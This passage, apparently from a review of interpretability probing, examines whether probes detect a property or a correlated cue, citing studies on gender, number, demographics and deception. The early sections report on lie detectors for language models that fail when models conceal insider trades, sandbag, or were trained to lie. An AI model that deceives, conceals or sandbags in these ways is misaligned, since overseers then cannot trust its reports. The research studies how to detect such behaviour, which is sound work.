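Probes for lying may likewise be detecting whether an answer follows instructions instead of whether it is true, as the Gemma 3 deception study suggested. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by asking a model a simple question, such as "What is 7+6?", and telling it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth will rank the wrong answer as more truthful.

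They also had models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Each question had a false answer, which the model gave in character, and a true answer, which it gave as an ordinary assistant. If each answer keeps its own system prompt, a probe can tell which is true from the prompt alone, so they repeated the test with both answers after the character's prompt.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers designed the probe in the last row, and the other probes are based on earlier work.

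| Probe's training data | Characters, separate prompts | Characters, same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, including negated ones | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
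| Statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

With separate prompts, the four older probes in the table look about equally good. When the prompt is shared, two of them fall below chance, and the formatting test reverses all four. Only one older probe in the study passed the formatting test, scoring 0.956, but it ranked another set exactly backwards. In that set, a character privately believed something false but had no instruction to say so.

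Another possible explanation for the formatting result is that the obedient answer is also the more probable text. Marks and Tegmark had shown that probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance at identifying true statements when the true ones tended to be less probable. To test the effect of probability separately, von Klinski and colleagues used examples that rewarded wrong answers, which made the wrong answer more probable than the right one. The probe trained on statements and the one trained on the follow-up question both scored 1.000 on this set, so probability alone cannot explain why they failed the formatting test.

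The new probe's training data included yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The label depended on whether the answer was factually correct, so obeying instructions no longer meant answering correctly. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because it wasn't trained on any.

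On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up-question probe was nearly perfect on all three sets designed to isolate a cue, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. Something else about the characters must have caused the low score, and the researchers don't yet know what.

### Age and gender on Twitter

In 2018 Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained a network to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. They found that a classifier could predict the tweeter's age group and gender from the network's vectors, even after extra training designed to remove this information. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, tested whether such classifiers worked on other data.

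The table gives their accuracy, in percent, for the network without the extra training. The researchers balanced each dataset, so the majority baseline is 50%.

| Test data | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets from the original sample | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | 50.9 |
| Tweets from another labelled collection | – | 51.6 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.4 |
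| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Almost all of the accuracy above 50% disappeared. With the extra training, accuracy on the original sample was 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender, and most results on other data were again close to 50%. An exception was age prediction on blogs, which at 55.1% was more accurate than on the original tweets.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish cues that work almost everywhere, such as "as a mother", from those that work only in one sample. The word "bling", for example, might suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. A cue of the first kind should have carried over to new tweets, so the classifiers had probably learned regularities peculiar to how the original sample was put together. They hadn't simply memorised individual people, because the held-out tweets came from authors who were absent from the training data.

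We cannot tell from the experiment which regularities the classifiers used. The researchers looked for them by asking 28 people to guess the writers' gender from ten tweets that the classifiers had labelled correctly and with high confidence. The guesses did not differ significantly between male and female writers. The researchers also trained a simpler model to imitate the classifiers' predictions from words and phrases, and those with the most weight had no obvious connection to age or gender.

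For gender, the new tweets make it unlikely that the change from tweets to longer texts was the only problem. For age, the new test data included no tweets, only other kinds of text. The network had learned from tweets, so its vectors for blogs and reviews may have contained less information about age. Barrett and colleagues could have checked this by training a new classifier on the blog vectors.

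A probe's ranking can even reverse on a new dataset. Laubrock trained a probe to distinguish human from AI writing in German news texts, then applied it to short chat messages. Its AUROC was about 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance, although probes trained on the chats could tell the two apart. Some difference between human and AI writing must be reversed between the two genres, but we can't tell from this result what that difference is.

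*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), the source of the follow-up-question probe, evaluates lie detectors on models that researchers had trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Detectors based on internal states improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, but did much worse on the trained models. The training could have changed how the models represent lies or removed cues that came from the prompt, and the drop alone does not show which.

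### Deception in new scenarios

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find out why a probe fails on a new dataset. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) They trained a deception probe on 231 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to role-playing scenarios with an opportunity to lie. They then tested it on three other situations:

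- The model, acting as a trader, reports on a trade that used inside information.
- The model has hidden such a trade and must say whether it used inside information.
- The model has instructions to do badly on some tasks on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The AUROCs were 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606. Probes trained on the new datasets themselves reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the two trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The vectors therefore contained something that separated honest from deceptive responses in each set, but it may not have been the same thing in every set, because a probe trained on sandbagging could rely on cues found only there.

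In a further experiment, Yoo and Skapars computed the principal components of the role-play vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. From the first 100, they selected a small set by repeatedly adding the component that most improved the probe's AUROC on the new dataset. They used the new dataset's labels to choose the components, but the probe's weights always came from the role-play data.

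With 8 to 15 components, the probe nearly matched probes trained on the new data. Its AUROC rose to 0.929 for the trading report and 0.832 for sandbagging on examples not used to choose the components. The role-play data could therefore have produced a much better probe for both situations. The ordinary probe failed because it put too much weight on other directions.

Using fewer components was not enough by itself. The same number of components, chosen by how much the vectors varied along them, did much worse on the trading report and sandbagging. The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full vectors.

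These choices still required labels from the new dataset, which someone building a deception detector may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component by comparing the role-play responses that scored highest and lowest on it, and to rate how likely that difference was to indicate deception in other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the trading report, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the one with the best components. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed only 25% of the gap.

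The descriptions suggest that the role-play probe used denial as a cue for lying. One of the components it relied on most separated denials and excuses from admissions, largely through the words "No" and "Yes". Lies in the role-playing scenarios may often be denials, but a dishonest trading report need not deny anything.

But the descriptions are an imperfect guide. One component, which the language model described as separating talk of medical leave from project updates, got a low rating, yet the search chose it for both the trading report and sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars also used only one language model and one training set, and they did not remove any component from the model to test its effect. Testing the suspected cue directly would require scenarios in which the honest answer is a denial and the lie is an admission.

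## Does a lower score mean that less is encoded?

Amini and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy on counterfactual sentences that standard probes overestimate how well gender and number can be predicted from a model's vectors. One objection is that the gender probes were right more than 90% of the time on the original sentences, so it isn't clear what they overestimated.

The answer depends on what "encode" means. Tiago Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell co-wrote both the Spanish study and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the main statement of the view behind the objection, so the dispute isn't between two rival groups.

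### Encoding as information

Mutual information measures how much a vector reduces our uncertainty about a property. For a property *T* and a vector *R*,

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).

H(*T*) is the entropy of the property, −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*), which is 1 bit for two equally common genders. H(*T* | *R*) is the average entropy that remains once we know the vector.

Suppose again that a sentence vector records only the topic, and that 100 sentences divide as follows.

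| | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 45 | 5 |
| Topic B | 5 | 45 |

Without the vector, the uncertainty about gender is 1 bit. With it, one gender has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, which leaves 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. The vector therefore carries 0.531 bits of information about gender, and on the information-theoretic view, carrying such information is all that encoding gender means. The topic does predict gender in this text, and a probe with 90% accuracy has correctly measured how well.

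If we add a counterfactual copy of every sentence, each cell of the table contains 50 sentences and the mutual information falls to zero, although the vectors are the same as before. Mutual information depends on how often each combination of vector and label occurs, so the same model can have 0.531 bits on one dataset and none on another. Under the definition in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a claim that a model represents a feature has to specify the distribution of inputs as well as the model and the location of the vector.

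### A probe's score is a lower bound

Nobody can compute the mutual information of real vectors exactly, but a probe gives a lower bound:

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − the probe's average surprise,

where the surprise for one example is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. For English parts of speech, the labels in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and a probe on multilingual BERT had an average surprise of 0.23. The vectors therefore carried at least about 3.38 bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so the paper recommends using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

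A bound can be very loose when the test data differ from the training data. A probe trained on the 100 sentences above assigns a probability of 0.9 to the usual gender for each topic. On the augmented set it is wrong half the time, and its average surprise is (0.152 + 3.322) / 2 = 1.737 bits. The bound is then 1 − 1.737 = −0.737 bits, which rules nothing out because mutual information is never negative. We would get the same number even if the vector also had an entry that recorded gender perfectly, as long as the probe gave that entry no weight.

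A standard probe's low score on augmented data is poor evidence that information is missing, even if the augmented set is the right test. A probe retrained on augmented data gives a better estimate of what is encoded, but its score is only a lower bound.

### Why information alone is not enough

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves an awkward consequence of the information-theoretic view. If no two inputs produce exactly the same vectors, a sentence's vectors contain exactly as much information about gender as the sentence does, because we could in principle recover the sentence from them. The same reasoning applies to the vector at a single word in BERT, since it depends on the whole sentence.

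We would therefore learn something about Spanish from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Real probes differ from perfect ones in how easily they can extract the information. The paper ends by recommending that researchers study this ease of extraction instead.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, attempt this by treating the probe as a learner with limited data. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is how much access to the vector reduces the learner's average surprise. It is zero before the learner has seen any examples. With unlimited data, it approaches the ordinary mutual information if the probe is flexible enough, and otherwise the most information that a probe of its type can extract. In between, it can be negative. With very little training data, learners that used BERT's vectors overfitted and predicted worse than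 learners that ignored them. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures how much usable information a vector adds to a baseline.

Neither measure settles the dispute about correlations, because both still depend on the data the researcher chooses. A topic that predicts gender in an ordinary corpus counts as information about gender, and it counts for more if it is easy to extract.

### Encoding as a response to change

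On the causal view, a vector encodes gender only if it changes when gender alone changes. By this standard, the topic-only vector doesn't encode gender at all.

The best argument for this view concerns what the rest of the model could do with the vector. Suppose the later layers receive only the topic and have to complete a Spanish sentence about a man who gave birth and is now tired. They would have no information favoring the masculine *cansado* over *cansada*, and the model would probably produce the feminine form. Saying that the vector encodes the topic predicts this mistake, while saying that it encodes gender would lead us to expect the right adjective.

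Amini and colleagues' paired estimates from two corpora agree closely, which suggests that the causal view also makes claims about a model less dependent on the corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that a part-of-speech probe may be detecting word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A researcher who wants to know what the model distinguishes would call that a mistake, even if the probe predicts part of speech accurately.

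Taken literally, though, the causal condition is almost as easy to satisfy as the informational one, because an intervention almost always changes something. The change matters only if it is similar from sentence to sentence.

Amini and colleagues tested this at the focus noun. They subtracted each pair's average from both of its vectors, leaving only the difference between the two versions, and looked for the directions along which these differences varied most. In BERT and RoBERTa, a single direction accounted for close to 20% of the variation. In GPT-2, one or two directions accounted for more than half. When they placed 20 random pairs along the main direction, the two genders were largely separate. This is good evidence that the focus noun's vector encodes gender in the causal sense. The analysis did not cover whole-sentence vectors, on which the gender probes' accuracy fell from above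 90% to around 60%.

Philosophers have a related argument about error. If a topic-only vector leads a probe to answer "feminine" for the man with six babies, the vector could be read as wrong about his gender or as right about the childbirth. Fred Dretske argued that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it. But as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, information in Dretske's sense is always true, whereas a representation can be false. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise argues that a state can have high mutual information with something without representing it, if representing means that the state's content affects what the system does next.

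*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's criterion that a test for representation must include the possibility of error, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still be enough to succeed at a particular task.

### Measuring information after breaking the correlation

The two views can use the same measure. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical language model that produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. One entry of its vector records whether the verb is singular or plural, and the other records the lemma, "go" or "walk".

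Because "go" is always singular here and "walk" is always plural, the lemma entry carries 0.88 bits about number, which is all the uncertainty about number in this example. Deleting the number entry would not remove this information, so a researcher would also have to delete the lemma entry to reduce the mutual information to zero.

Guerner and colleagues instead calculate counterfactual mutual information, which treats the two entries as independent by pairing each lemma value with each number value in proportion to how common they are. The lemma entry then carries no information about number, so the measure correctly identifies the number entry as the one that matters. The causal information bottleneck, described in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), makes a similar change to another information measure by calculating relevance under interventions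 on the input.

In our example with two topics, adding the counterfactual copies also broke the correlation in the sentences. So the remaining disagreement is about which distribution to use when deciding whether a vector "encodes" gender. For a claim about the model, the distribution without the correlation is better, because otherwise we could mistake a correlation in the corpus for a distinction the model makes.

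But to break the correlation, Guerner and colleagues' method uses combinations of entries that the model would never produce, and they accept that the independence they assume probably never holds in practice. Edited sentences have a milder form of the same problem.

### Are the edited sentences too strange?

Defenders of the original score can still object that probes fail on sentences like *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés* only because the language model handles such odd input badly.

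Edited sentences are unfamiliar to both the standard probe, which was never trained on vectors from them, and the language model, which has rarely, if ever, processed sentences like them. Retraining the probe on augmented data removes only the probe's unfamiliarity. In the Spanish study, retraining improved accuracy considerably, and the improvement must have come from the probe because the language model stayed frozen. The retrained probes were still much less accurate than the standard probes were on the original data. The model's difficulty with odd sentences, the loss of useful context, and mistakes in the editing could account for some of that gap.

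We can estimate how much of the drop in the standard probes' accuracy could be due to oddness. If a vector simply lost its information about the sentence, we would expect a probe trained on balanced data to guess and be right about half the time. The whole-sentence gender probes must have scored about 30% or lower on the copies, which suggests that a cue misled them.

The original data were not balanced, however, which weakens this argument. In AnCora, 83.5% of the original focus nouns are masculine, so a probe might answer "masculine" whenever a vector is uninformative. Only 16.5% of the copies are masculine. Suppose a probe gets 16.5% of the odd copies right and 90% of the others. Its accuracy on all the copies would fall to 30% only if about 82% of them were odd:

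0.82 × 16.5% + 0.18 × 90% ≈ 30%.

That share seems too high. Many copies, such as the one about the female programmer, are ordinary, and about a quarter are ungrammatical. Oddness probably contributed to the fall but is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Controls for odd input

Amini and colleagues did not report separate scores for plausible and implausible copies. Researchers could sort the copies by native speakers' plausibility ratings or by the probability that a model such as GPT-2 assigns to each.

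The implausible copies usually have a context that suggests the old gender, so both explanations predict a low score on them. The comparison therefore also needs sentences that are odd for other reasons.

| Odd sentence | Gender the context suggests | Accuracy if oddness is the problem | Accuracy if the probe relies on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The man gave birth to 6 babies") | The wrong one | Low | Low |
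| *La mujer dio a luz a 6 ríos* ("The woman gave birth to 6 rivers") | The right one | Low | High |
| *La programadora escribió el río* ("The programmer wrote the river") | Neither | Low | Same as with "code" instead of "river" |

Another control is to run a number probe on the existing sentences. Changing a noun's gender doesn't change its number, so the probe should do equally well on the gender-changed copies and their originals. If its accuracy also falls, the edits have probably disturbed the vectors in some general way. Scoring masculine and feminine copies separately would also help explain a gender probe's errors. A probe that defaults to "masculine" will get most of the masculine copies right, whereas a probe misled by context should do badly on both.

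Researchers could also make edited sentences familiar by training the language model itself on them, but that would change the model's vectors, so the results would apply to a different model.

### When a correlation is good enough

Some people train probes only to get a working detector. A correlated signal may be good enough for them, provided the correlation also holds where they will use the probe.

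In the earlier example, the gender entry was right 80% of the time and the topic entry matched the gender in 90% of sentences, so the topic-only probe was more accurate on ordinary data. On other data, its accuracy equals the share of sentences in which topic and gender match, so it remains the better choice until that share falls below 80%. Requiring a causal probe would mean more errors on ordinary text.

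Researchers may not notice when the correlation between a concept and its accompanying features weakens. A probe can use many such features in a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and a researcher can check only a few of them. To measure how far ordinary probes rely on these features, *Probing the Probes* compared ordinary probes with classifiers deliberately trained to detect features that merely accompany a concept. The only direct check is to test the probe on labelled examples from the setting where it will be used.

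Such examples can be hard to get when they matter most. A lie detector that responds to an instruction to lie will work as long as every lie follows one, but its users probably care more about lies told without one. People may also change their behaviour once they know what a detector responds to, which can break a previously reliable correlation.

Each position therefore supports a different claim.

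| Position | Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic | The vector helps to predict gender in text like this corpus. | A probe that beats the baseline on held-out original data | Whether the vector responds to gender or only to its usual context |
| Causal | Changing only the gender changes the vector in a consistent way. | A retrained probe that beats the baseline on augmented data, including nouns absent from its training | Whether the model uses the difference |
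| Practical | The probe detects gender well enough for a particular use. | High accuracy on labelled examples from that use | What the probe is detecting, and when it will stop working |

In the Spanish study, the accuracy above 90% on whole-sentence vectors supports the first claim. The fall to around 60% shows that the standard probes did not detect gender reliably without its usual context. The vectors could still contain information about gender, and the improvement after retraining is evidence that they do.

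## Which errors do other checks on probes catch?

Most other checks on probes are designed to catch errors besides spurious correlations, such as a probe memorising words or detecting information that the model never uses. A probe that relies on context can pass many of these checks.

### Control tasks

Most English words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can label them fairly well just by recognising them. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a probe could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without detecting what the word does in its sentence.

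To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label. If the draw makes "walk" an adjective, it counts as an adjective wherever it occurs, in training and test sentences alike. Grammar is no help in predicting these labels, so the probe has to memorise them one word at a time. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

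selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

They tried it on English text with 45 part-of-speech labels, using vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
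| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not help, and the large network's selectivity with it was 4.1.

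Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which would give a probe on that layer an advantage unrelated to grammar.

### How a context cue passes the control task

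*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The topic-only vector from earlier sections, on which a gender probe scores 90%, is a counterexample.

For the control task, we give each noun a random gender. If both topics contain many different nouns, about half the nouns in each will be labeled feminine, so the topic no longer predicts the label and the probe scores about 50%. The probe's selectivity is 90 − 50 = 40 points, higher than any in the table above.

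The random labels break the link between gender and topic as well as the link between gender and grammar. Topic therefore raises accuracy only on the real labels, and the whole increase is added to the probe's selectivity. A vector that makes individual words hard to recognise will score particularly well on this check, whatever else it contains.

Hewitt and Liang found signs of a misleading cue when they inspected their probes' mistakes by hand. The large neural-network probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct label was singular. They suspect that it combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name. The linear probe made this mistake less often.

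Other researchers have questioned whether control tasks measure even memorisation cleanly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights, so it must depend on the vectors as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang had reasoned that only the probe can learn random labels, because the representation cannot contain them, but in their own experiments the same linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels from ELMo's first layer and about 65% from its second.

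*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for a control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for new words, which would be a poor way to learn grammar.

That paper instead subtracts the information in a simpler version of the vector, such as a static word embedding. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two approaches have very similar errors if both use a probe's average surprise. In practice, selectivity uses accuracy, and the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16 across English, French and Spanish. Correlations were about as low when the same criterion was computed with accuracy and with surprise, so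 the choice of measure seems to matter at least as much as the choice of control.

### Description length

In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring both how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much effort it takes to extract that property. In their setup, two people have the same vectors, but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible.

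She sends a first block of labels without compression. Both people then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so good predictions make labels cheap. They retrain after each block until she has sent them all. The total is the description length:

L = *n*₁ log₂ *K* + the sum of −log₂ *p* over all later labels,

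where *n*₁ is the number of labels in the first block and *K* is the number of possible labels.

With random labels, the label of each new word takes about as many bits to encode as it would without a probe, because the earlier words give no clue to it. A probe could eventually score well by memorising the labels, but the description would still be long. If the labels follow a simple rule, they take few bits to encode once the probe has learned it.

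A spurious correlation can also be a simple rule. Encoding the genders of 1,000 nouns without any vectors takes 1,000 bits if both genders are equally common. With the topic-only vector, it takes about 469 bits, or 0.469 per noun, plus the bits needed to learn which topic goes with which gender. With a vector that recorded gender itself but was wrong 20% of the time, it would take about 722 bits, so description length would favour the topic-only vector.

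### Conditional probing

Conditional probing measures what a vector adds to a baseline. Researchers train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the vector together. They then calculate

gain = average surprise with the baseline − average surprise with the baseline and the vector.

The baseline is often a static embedding of the word, so the gain measures only what the model has added. It can also be a suspected cue, such as the topic, in which case the topic-only vector has a gain of 0.469 − 0.469 = 0 bits. A vector with both the topic entry and the gender entry that is right 80% of the time reduces the surprise to about 0.364 bits, a gain of about 0.105 bits. This check can therefore distinguish the two vectors, which neither a control task nor description length does.

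This check works only for cues the researcher has thought of and can label. For example, if the vector also records that a sentence mentions a husband, and such mentions are more common in sentences with feminine nouns, that information will count as a gain over the topic.

A positive gain is also a property of the vector, not of any particular probe, so a probe trained in the ordinary way on the same vector might still rely mostly on the topic.

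### Untrained models

Running the same probe on a model with random weights shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on the model's training. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors, which do not depend on context, through an untrained network. A linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The neural network probe scored 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer.

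The linear probe's selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on the trained second layer. The probe could recognise individual words more easily from the untrained vectors and may have relied on them more, so its accuracy doesn't show that training taught the second layer nothing about parts of speech. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman had found in 2018 that trained models did better than untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples.

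Comparing a probe's accuracy on trained and untrained models can miss a spurious correlation because training may make the correlated feature easier to detect. An untrained model's sentence vector might keep traces of the words *dio a luz* ("gave birth"), while a trained model might represent births, pregnancies and midwives similarly. A gender probe could then do much better on the trained model while still relying on the topic. If the probe scored equally well on both models, we would know that its accuracy didn't require training, but not whether it was detecting gender or a correlated cue.

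### Latent causal probing

Researchers sometimes know exactly how the text was produced. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses this knowledge to separate what the language model has learned from what the probe learns in its own training.

Jin and Rinard studied a language model with 350 million parameters, trained on short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The programs have six to ten steps and use five actions, such as "move", "turn right" and "put marker". Each training example includes the program and the grid before and after it runs, but not the states in between, which they call latent.

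The probes predict these latent states from the model's vectors. High accuracy alone would not prove that the model tracks the robot, because the starting grid and the actions are in the text. A probe that could recover both from the vectors might learn the language's rules during its own training and work out the states itself.

To control for this, Jin and Rinard change the rules. "Turn right" might now mean "move", for example, which gives a new sequence of states. They train a second probe on the same language model to predict these new states. If the probe computes the states entirely by itself, it should be equally accurate under either set of rules. If it is more accurate under the original rules, the advantage presumably comes from the model, which has processed only text that follows them.

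The argument can be made exact. Let acc(*A*, *B*) be the accuracy when the language model has learned from text that follows rules *A*, and researchers train and test the probe with rules *B*. With *M* for the original rules and *M*′ for the new ones, the model's contribution is

acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*′, *M*).

The second term requires another language model, trained on text that follows the new rules, which would be expensive. Jin and Rinard use acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*, *M*′) instead, which requires only another probe. They prove that a positive result is enough if two conditions hold:

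- acc(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*), so the new rules are not simply harder.
- acc(*M*, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*′, *M*), so the new rules are also no harder for a model trained on the wrong ones.

The proof is short. If acc(*M*, *M*) is greater than acc(*M*, *M*′), then by the second condition acc(*M*, *M*) is also greater than acc(*M*′, *M*), so the model's contribution is positive. The first condition gives the same conclusion with the two sets of rules swapped.

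Jin and Rinard found that their language model represented the latent states. They also separated states that the training data fully determined from states it left open, where more than one set of rules would have produced the same text. They trained probes on the first group and tested them on the second, and the results again supported their finding. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model's representations generalise to new sequences of actions.

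This is a better control than random labels because the alternative task also has rules, similar in complexity to the originals. It also controls for some correlations, because a cue that predicts the states equally well under both sets of rules raises both accuracies and cancels in the subtraction. But a cue that works only under the original rules could still be mistaken for knowledge of the states.

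The method is hard to apply to ordinary language. Jin and Rinard point out that for a part-of-speech probe, we would need to know what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Checking the two conditions directly would also require the second language model, so researchers need some other reason to believe the conditions hold, such as a symmetry between the two sets of rules.

### Properties the model doesn't need

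The checks so far don't test whether the model uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can find a property in a model's representations even when the model doesn't need that property for its task.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues built three training sets from MultiNLI. Each set held one grammatical property constant, so that property could not help a model choose among the three answers. The main verb of every sentence was in the past tense in the first set, every subject was singular in the second, and every direct object was singular in the third.

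They trained one set of models on these data and another on equally large random samples of MultiNLI, in which the property varied. They then trained probes to predict the property from the models' sentence vectors. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence. The majority baseline is 50%.

| Property | Training pairs | Property varied | Property constant |
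|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 69,652 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 102,452 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 43,178 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The results were similar for the other three models, and keeping the property constant never lowered accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Word memorisation cannot explain these results, because the words that carried the property in the probes' test set did not appear in their training set.

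Much of the information came from the GloVe word embeddings that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random embeddings instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, the tense probe's accuracy for the same network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above the baseline, and keeping the tense constant again made little difference.

The special training sets were not perfectly constant. Ravichander and colleagues labelled the sentences with a parser, and their rules agreed with existing labels only 88% to 89% of the time. The models may therefore have seen some present-tense sentences, though not enough to make tense useful.

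Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. The model had to decide whether two strings made of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random position in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less accurately when the model's vectors were smaller.

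So a model can encode a property it doesn't need. The experiments used recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers like BERT, but one clear case is enough to show that we can't safely infer that a model needs a property just because a probe can predict it.

Ravichander and colleagues also note that their probes may have detected something merely correlated with the property.

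### Amnesic probing

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the vectors and checking whether the model's output changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as amnesic probing. If a model can no longer choose the right verb form after losing information about grammatical number, it presumably needed that information.

The usual removal technique is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Researchers train a linear probe for the property and subtract from each vector *r* the part that lies along the probe's weights *w*:

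*r*′ = *r* − (*w*·*r* / |*w*|²) *w*.

The probe now gives every vector the same score. Another probe might still predict the property from a different direction, so the researchers train a new one on the edited vectors and remove its direction too. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than the baseline, then pass the edited vectors through the rest of the model.

However, this method relies on the probe to identify what to remove. If the probe gives weight to the context as well as the property, the edit will damage both.

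The eight-point example from earlier illustrates this. The widest-margin probe trained on the four original vectors weighted the property entry and the context entry equally. Removing its direction changes each vector as follows:

(property, context) → ((property − context) / 2, (context − property) / 2).

Now suppose the model's own task depends only on the context, and it answers "yes" when the context entry is above zero. It gets all eight vectors right and never uses the property. After the edit, the vector (4, 1.5) becomes (1.25, −1.25), so the model's answer changes from "yes" to "no". For (−4, −1.5), the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using the property.

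Kumar and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing occurs in general when their lemma about probes applies, and that later steps cannot undo it. Each further step usually also shortens the vectors, so enough steps can erase everything in them. Vectors with only two entries have only two different directions to remove.

They tested the removal on artificial text, natural language inference, sentiment, and tweets that may mention another user. The stronger the correlation between the property and the model's task, the more of the information needed for the task INLP removed, until the model was guessing at random. Some of their classifiers did not initially use the property. Removal still either lowered these classifiers' accuracy or made them start using the property, however weak the correlation.

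A common safeguard is to remove the same number of random directions and check that this does less damage. This can rule out the possibility that any edit of that size would harm the model, but it does not rule out contamination. A direction that mixes gender with topic is likely to matter more than a random one even if the model uses only the topic.

Another weakness of INLP is that it makes random changes to the vectors. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) proposes replacing INLP with either of the two methods in its title. Mean projection removes only the direction between the average vectors of the two classes, so it makes far fewer changes.

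A more precise edit still needs the right target. In the earlier model where each vector is *T***u** + *N***v** plus noise, with *T* for the property and *N* for a correlated feature, the difference between the class averages is

**u** + (2κ − 1)**v**,

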